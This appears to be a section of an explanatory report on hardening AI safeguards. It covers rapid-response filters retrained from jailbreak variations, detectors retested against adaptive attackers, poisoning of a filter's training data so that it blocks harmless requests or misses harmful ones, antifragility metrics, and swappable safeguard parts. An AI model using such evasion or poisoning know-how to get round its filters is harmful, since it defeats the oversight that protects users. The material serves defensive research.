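A repair that blocks only the reported attack will soon fail, because attackers can vary it. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a filter could learn to block a whole type of jailbreak from very few examples. The study used six types of attack against GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, each with a filter that checked incoming requests.

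For each type of jailbreak, the researchers gave a language model one successful example and had it write up to 1,000 variations aimed at other harmful requests. They then retrained the filter on these variations and on ordinary requests. The success rate fell by a factor of more than 240 for new attacks of the same types, and by a factor of more than 15 for modified versions that the filter had not seen.

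Most of this improvement depended on the variations. The average success rate across both kinds of attack was 12% when the researchers retrained the filter only on the original examples, and about 1.3% with the full set of variations. An alternative repair, using rules that searched for patterns in the text, worked well against attacks of the same type but lost much more of its effect against the modified versions than the retrained filter did.

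The retrained filter refused hardly any more ordinary requests than before. This result may be too favourable, because the ordinary requests used for training and testing came from the same public collection. The researchers had also chosen the modified attacks in advance, so nobody tried to break the repaired filter.

*Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2026) included that missing test, but for detectors of accounts that governments use to run influence campaigns on Twitter. Simulated accounts chose the emotion, type and timing of each post, while a detector decided whether to flag the account, clear it or keep watching. The accounts and the detector took turns learning from each other.

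Tian and Rizoiu then froze each detector and trained new simulated accounts to evade it, starting from three kinds of behaviour. For each detector, the table gives the results for the starting behaviour that produced the accounts hardest to catch.

| How they trained the detector | Accounts missed before the renewed attack | Accounts missed after it |
|---|---|---|
| On past campaigns only | 46% | 81% |
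| Against accounts that had first practised on a fixed detector | 33% | 64% |
| Against many kinds of account, in random order | 22% | 37% |
| Against many kinds of account, from easiest to hardest | 15% | 23% |

After the renewed attack, the detector in the second row missed 31% of accounts of the kind it had trained against, but 64% of another kind. Retraining a filter against one determined attacker may therefore give an operator little protection against the next.

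Even the best detector got worse under renewed attack, and the attackers had a limited training budget, so attackers who trained longer might have done better. The detector also wrongly flagged about 10% of ordinary accounts, which would be far too many on a real platform, where nearly all accounts are honest. The experiment studied patterns of posting, so its results may not carry over to chatbots. But it suggests testing any repair by freezing the repaired system and letting new attackers train against it.

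### When attackers poison the repairs

Training a safeguard on past attacks lets attackers influence what it learns. *Rapid Poison* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) studied the repair method of Peng and colleagues, which the paper says Anthropic has adopted in its safeguards. The study found that tainting 1% of a filter's training data could make the filter block up to 100% of certain kinds of harmless request or miss up to 96% of harmful ones.

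Huang and colleagues argue that such a system can't simultaneously adapt quickly, treat unfamiliar harmless requests well, and resist manipulation. Their experiments support a weaker conclusion. Screening the examples beforehand caught about 90% of the tainted ones. Using a more resistant model to write the variations stopped one of the attacks completely, but the researchers had not adapted the attack to that model and expect that a better attack could succeed.

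The usual tests of a retrained filter before release should catch some poisoning, but only if they are detailed enough. A filter that blocks every question about contract law may look normal on average, because such questions are a tiny share of traffic. The operator should compare the old and new filters subject by subject and investigate any sudden change. It can also limit how much of the training data comes from any one group of accounts. These checks take time, so an operator might restrict the affected subject and wait to retrain until it has reviewed the training examples.

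### Whether a system can gain from attacks

Some researchers hope that attacks can leave a system stronger than before. Nassim Nicholas Taleb coined the word "antifragile" for things that improve under stress, whereas robust things only withstand it. *Position* (Jin and Lee, 2025) argues that AI safety should aim for antifragility and defines it mathematically.

Developers choose the system's behaviour using an imperfect picture of the world, in which some dangers look impossible or harmless. Let Δ(*t*) be the gap at time *t* between the value of the best possible behaviour in the real world and the value of what the system actually does. In simplified form, the average gap over *T* updates is

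*R*(*T*) = (Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(*T*)) / *T*.

Jin and Lee call a system antifragile if *R*(*T*) falls over time, apart from random variation, and fragile if it rises. By this standard, passing one safety test shows very little, because what matters is whether developers understand the world better after discovering each new danger.

Under this definition, a system can count as antifragile while it is getting worse, because the average gap can keep falling after the gap itself has started to grow. If the gaps are 10, 6, 2 and 4, the averages are 10, 8, 6 and 5.5, so the average falls at every update even though the gap doubles at the last one. Nobody can measure the gap exactly, since that would require knowing the best possible behaviour. An operator could instead track how often new adaptive attackers succeed after each repair, and look at the latest result as well as the average.

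Jin and Lee argue that frequent updates are not enough, because they are reactive and new weaknesses can appear faster than developers can patch them. They expect some readers to object that safety requires caution rather than experiments. They agree that developers should keep their ordinary safeguards, and propose stress tests in simulations or on a small scale, where failures do no lasting harm. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to design systems that reliably shrink the gap, especially when attackers adapt faster than developers do.

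The evidence supports relying on repairs only under certain conditions. Filters can learn a good deal from a single attack, but the operator has to notice the attack, and the training data has to be clean. The harm from the first successful attack also has to be tolerable, and Peng and colleagues warn that rapid repair may be inadequate when a single answer could cause great damage.

### Building with replaceable parts

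Repairs are faster when designers have planned for parts to fail. Internet engineers apply this idea to encryption and call it cryptographic agility. Two computers can communicate securely only if both support the same algorithms, so a protocol that works with just one algorithm has no secure alternative when someone finds a flaw in that algorithm. Housley (2015), in *Guidelines for Cryptographic Algorithm Agility and Selecting Mandatory-to-Implement Algorithms* (RFC 7696), gives advice on designing protocols that can move from one set of required algorithms to another. In many protocols, the two sides begin by agreeing on an algorithm that both support, so engineers can add a new one while the old one is still in use. They eventually have to remove the old one, or an attacker may be able to make the two sides use it.

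Computers worldwide are now going through such a change. On 2 December 2026 the US government urged organisations to move faster to post-quantum cryptography, newer standards designed to resist quantum computers. Eight large technology companies backed the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI disclosed that their unreleased models had helped reveal weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use. The new standards rely on different mathematics and don't share these weaknesses. Both companies had planned to switch over several years but now aim to finish in the first half of 2027, so the change takes months even with a replacement available.

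An AI operator can make safeguards easier to replace by keeping the filter, the permission rules and the fallback model separate from the main model. Anthropic could add a classifier to Fable 5 within weeks, and by August it had replaced Opus 4.8 with Opus 5 as the fallback for biology without changing the rest of the system. A replacement should also fail in different ways from the part it replaces, as the new cryptographic standards do.

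The main model is the hardest part to replace, because customers build products around its behaviour. An operator can keep an older model available for emergencies, but attackers may know that model's weaknesses well. The operator therefore has to keep testing the older model against new attacks, even while nobody is using it.
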